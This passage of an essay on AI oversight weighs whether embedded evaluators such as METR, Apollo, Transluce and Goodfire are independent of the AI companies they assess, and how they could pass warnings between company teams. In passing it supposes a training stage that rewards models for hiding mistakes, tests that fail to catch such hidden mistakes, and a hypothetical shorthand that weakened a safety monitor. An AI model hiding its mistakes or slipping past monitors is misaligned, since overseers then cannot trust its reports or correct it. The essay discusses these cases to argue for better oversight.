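Gyges considers personal ties the most serious conflict of interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client would generally have to withdraw from the audit.

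Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a great deal of money. It also received $10 million from a RAND program funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. METR is also much smaller than Anthropic, which employs thousands of people. It has about 35 employees, and Gyges doubts that more than a small fraction of them evaluate models. Anthropic can also remove METR at any time.

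Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and METR's work since then partly answers the concern about social ties. METR reported that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold and that the company had removed most of the best evidence. In May, it had also called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. These findings are more critical than one would expect from evaluators who wanted only to please their friends.

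It isn't a severe test, however, because Amodei was already warning in public that AI development was going too fast. METR's main finding supported his argument, and White's letter to Parliament broadly accepts the finding. Nobody yet knows what Anthropic would do about a finding that called for withdrawing a profitable model.

Apollo's argument about timing is the strongest reply to Gyges, although Apollo did not write it as one. Even if embedded evaluators are weak regulators, they can examine training and internal use, which no outsider would otherwise see. Anthropic could end the arrangement, but it would have to explain why to everyone who had heard it promise access.

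This reply justifies having METR inside the company, but not treating it as a substitute for a regulator. Gyges fears that companies will use voluntary evaluators to avoid real oversight, and that fear becomes more reasonable the more they compare METR to a bank supervisor. Some of the defects are easy to reduce. METR could keep people with close friends at Anthropic off the team, and Anthropic could sign a fixed-term contract that bars it from cancelling over a finding.

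### Whether staff hear more

Most of these terms govern what reaches the public. Evaluators could also pass warnings between an AI company's teams, but only if the company lets them.

An outside evaluator with wide access is a cross-cleared reviewer. Like Feynman at Oak Ridge, they may notice a danger that people who know about only one project can't see. At the hypothetical lab where Maya's new shorthand weakened a monitor, an evaluator who had read about both projects could spot the problem without her help. But the evaluator would then have the same difficulty as Maya, because telling the monitoring team might reveal a secret of Maya's project. A company should decide in advance what its evaluators may tell staff outside a project, and let them send the same kind of short notice that would have helped Maya.

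OpenAI's division of the work makes such discoveries less likely. Suppose Apollo learns that one stage of training rewards models for hiding mistakes, and Transluce learns that the company's tests wouldn't detect hidden mistakes. Either finding alone would be a modest concern, but together they would be urgent. Unless OpenAI lets the four organizations share their findings with each other, its evaluators will be compartmentalized too.

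Goodfire's agreement helps people inside OpenAI the most, because the company's researchers will use Goodfire's findings to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment, and it does little to reassure the public. But warning an engineer who can fix a fault may prevent more harm than describing the fault in a published report.

METR's work could also inform more of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic justified its redactions by citing the risk of helping other developers, but that risk is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from employees who already know the methods. The company could give each team a version of the report that restores the passages about its own work. Employees could then tell METR if it had misinterpreted evidence they supplied.

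Evaluators could also make staff less vigilant. An engineer who sees something odd may assume METR's team has noticed it too, but six people can't watch everything thousands of employees do. OpenAI's dismissal of a researcher who had been METR's contact may make others there reluctant to talk to evaluators.

The companies could find out which effect is stronger if each evaluator published how many concerns employees brought to it, how many of those were new to the responsible team, and how many led to a change. If the second number stayed near zero, the evaluators would be informing the public but adding little to what the company's teams knew.
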